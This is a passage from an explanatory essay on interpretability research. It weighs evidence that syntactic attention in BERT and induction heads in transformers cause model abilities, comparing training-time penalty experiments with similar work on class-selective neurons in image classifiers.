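Their best argument is that when the intervention moves the structure onset, the capabilities onset still comes after it. If the order in the normal model were a coincidence, we would expect it to change in at least some of the other models. However, the penalty or reward may have moved both onsets. If learning to attend by position leads first to syntactic attention and then to better sentence judgements, anything that speeds up or delays this learning will move both onsets and keep their order. The argument also doesn't apply to models in which the penalty lasts, because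 they show neither onset clearly.

Penalising one grammatical relation at a time would give more convincing evidence. If penalising subject-verb links lowered scores only on tests of subject-verb agreement, and penalising determiner-noun links lowered scores only on tests of determiners, a general loss of local attention could not easily explain the results.

### Other structures that turned out not to matter

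A penalty on an interpretable structure does not always make a network worse. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used the same kind of experiment on image classifiers. (Leavitt is also an author of the BERT study.) They examined class-selective neurons, which respond mostly to one kind of image, such as pictures of cats. Their selectivity index compares a neuron's average response to its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average response to the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

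$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A neuron with an average response of 0.9 to cats and 0.1 to everything else has an index of 0.8. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Leavitt and Morcos added the average index to the training loss so they could penalise or reward selectivity.

In one network, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. In another, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. They concluded that selectivity in individual neurons was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for classifying images.

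They also checked whether the selectivity had just shifted to combinations of neurons, and found that the penalty had reduced it there too. A similar check for BERT would be to train a parser on the suppressed model's internal vectors. If the parser still recovered the dependency links, the penalty would have changed how the model stores or moves syntactic information without eliminating it.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) then found that the penalty's effect depends on when it is applied (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*). They applied it to the early and intermediate layers of a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, during training. Selectivity in these layers rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell. A strong penalty from the start of training lowered accuracy throughout, but the same penalty did almost no harm if it began after the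 first epoch. When they lifted a penalty applied from the start after the first few epochs, the network recovered slowly, over more than 20 epochs.

They describe the selective neurons that remain in these layers after training as vestiges of a structure that was useful only early in training. But rewarding selectivity even during the first four epochs made the network perform much worse than one trained normally.

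Chen and colleagues always started the penalty on syntactic attention at step 0. The important missing experiment for BERT is to start it after BLiMP accuracy has levelled off. If accuracy then stayed normal, that would mean BERT needs syntactic attention only while learning grammar. If accuracy fell and did not recover, BERT would probably still depend on it.

Starting the penalty late in training would also help show whether it does general damage. In ResNet-50, the strong penalty was nearly harmless when it started late, so its strength alone could not explain the harm it did when applied from the start of training. The BERT experiments have no comparable check.

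### What happened to the case for induction heads?

Olsson and colleagues used a different kind of intervention, which made a structure easier to form. An induction head normally needs help from another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the token after it. A one-layer model therefore can't form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues changed the keys so that each one mixes in the key of the previous token:

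$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(a)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. As predicted, one-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text, whereas ordinary one-layer models never did. Models with two or more layers improved earlier than usual.

In one respect, this is better evidence than a penalty, because many changes can damage a model but few would give a one-layer model an ability it normally lacks. But information about the previous token could also help other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They consider their test-time removals stronger evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text.

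Later work has narrowed what induction heads explain. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how 12 language models work out a task from a few examples. Performance, especially in larger models, depended mainly on a different kind of head, which represents the task itself. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps a model develop the more complex mechanism.

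*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models also have heads that copy whole words or concepts, in parallel with the heads that copy single tokens. Disabling the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

Induction heads cause some kinds of copying, but the ability that improved alongside them also depends on other heads. BLiMP accuracy is an average over many abilities, and syntactic heads could be essential for some of them, useful only during training for others, and irrelevant to the rest.
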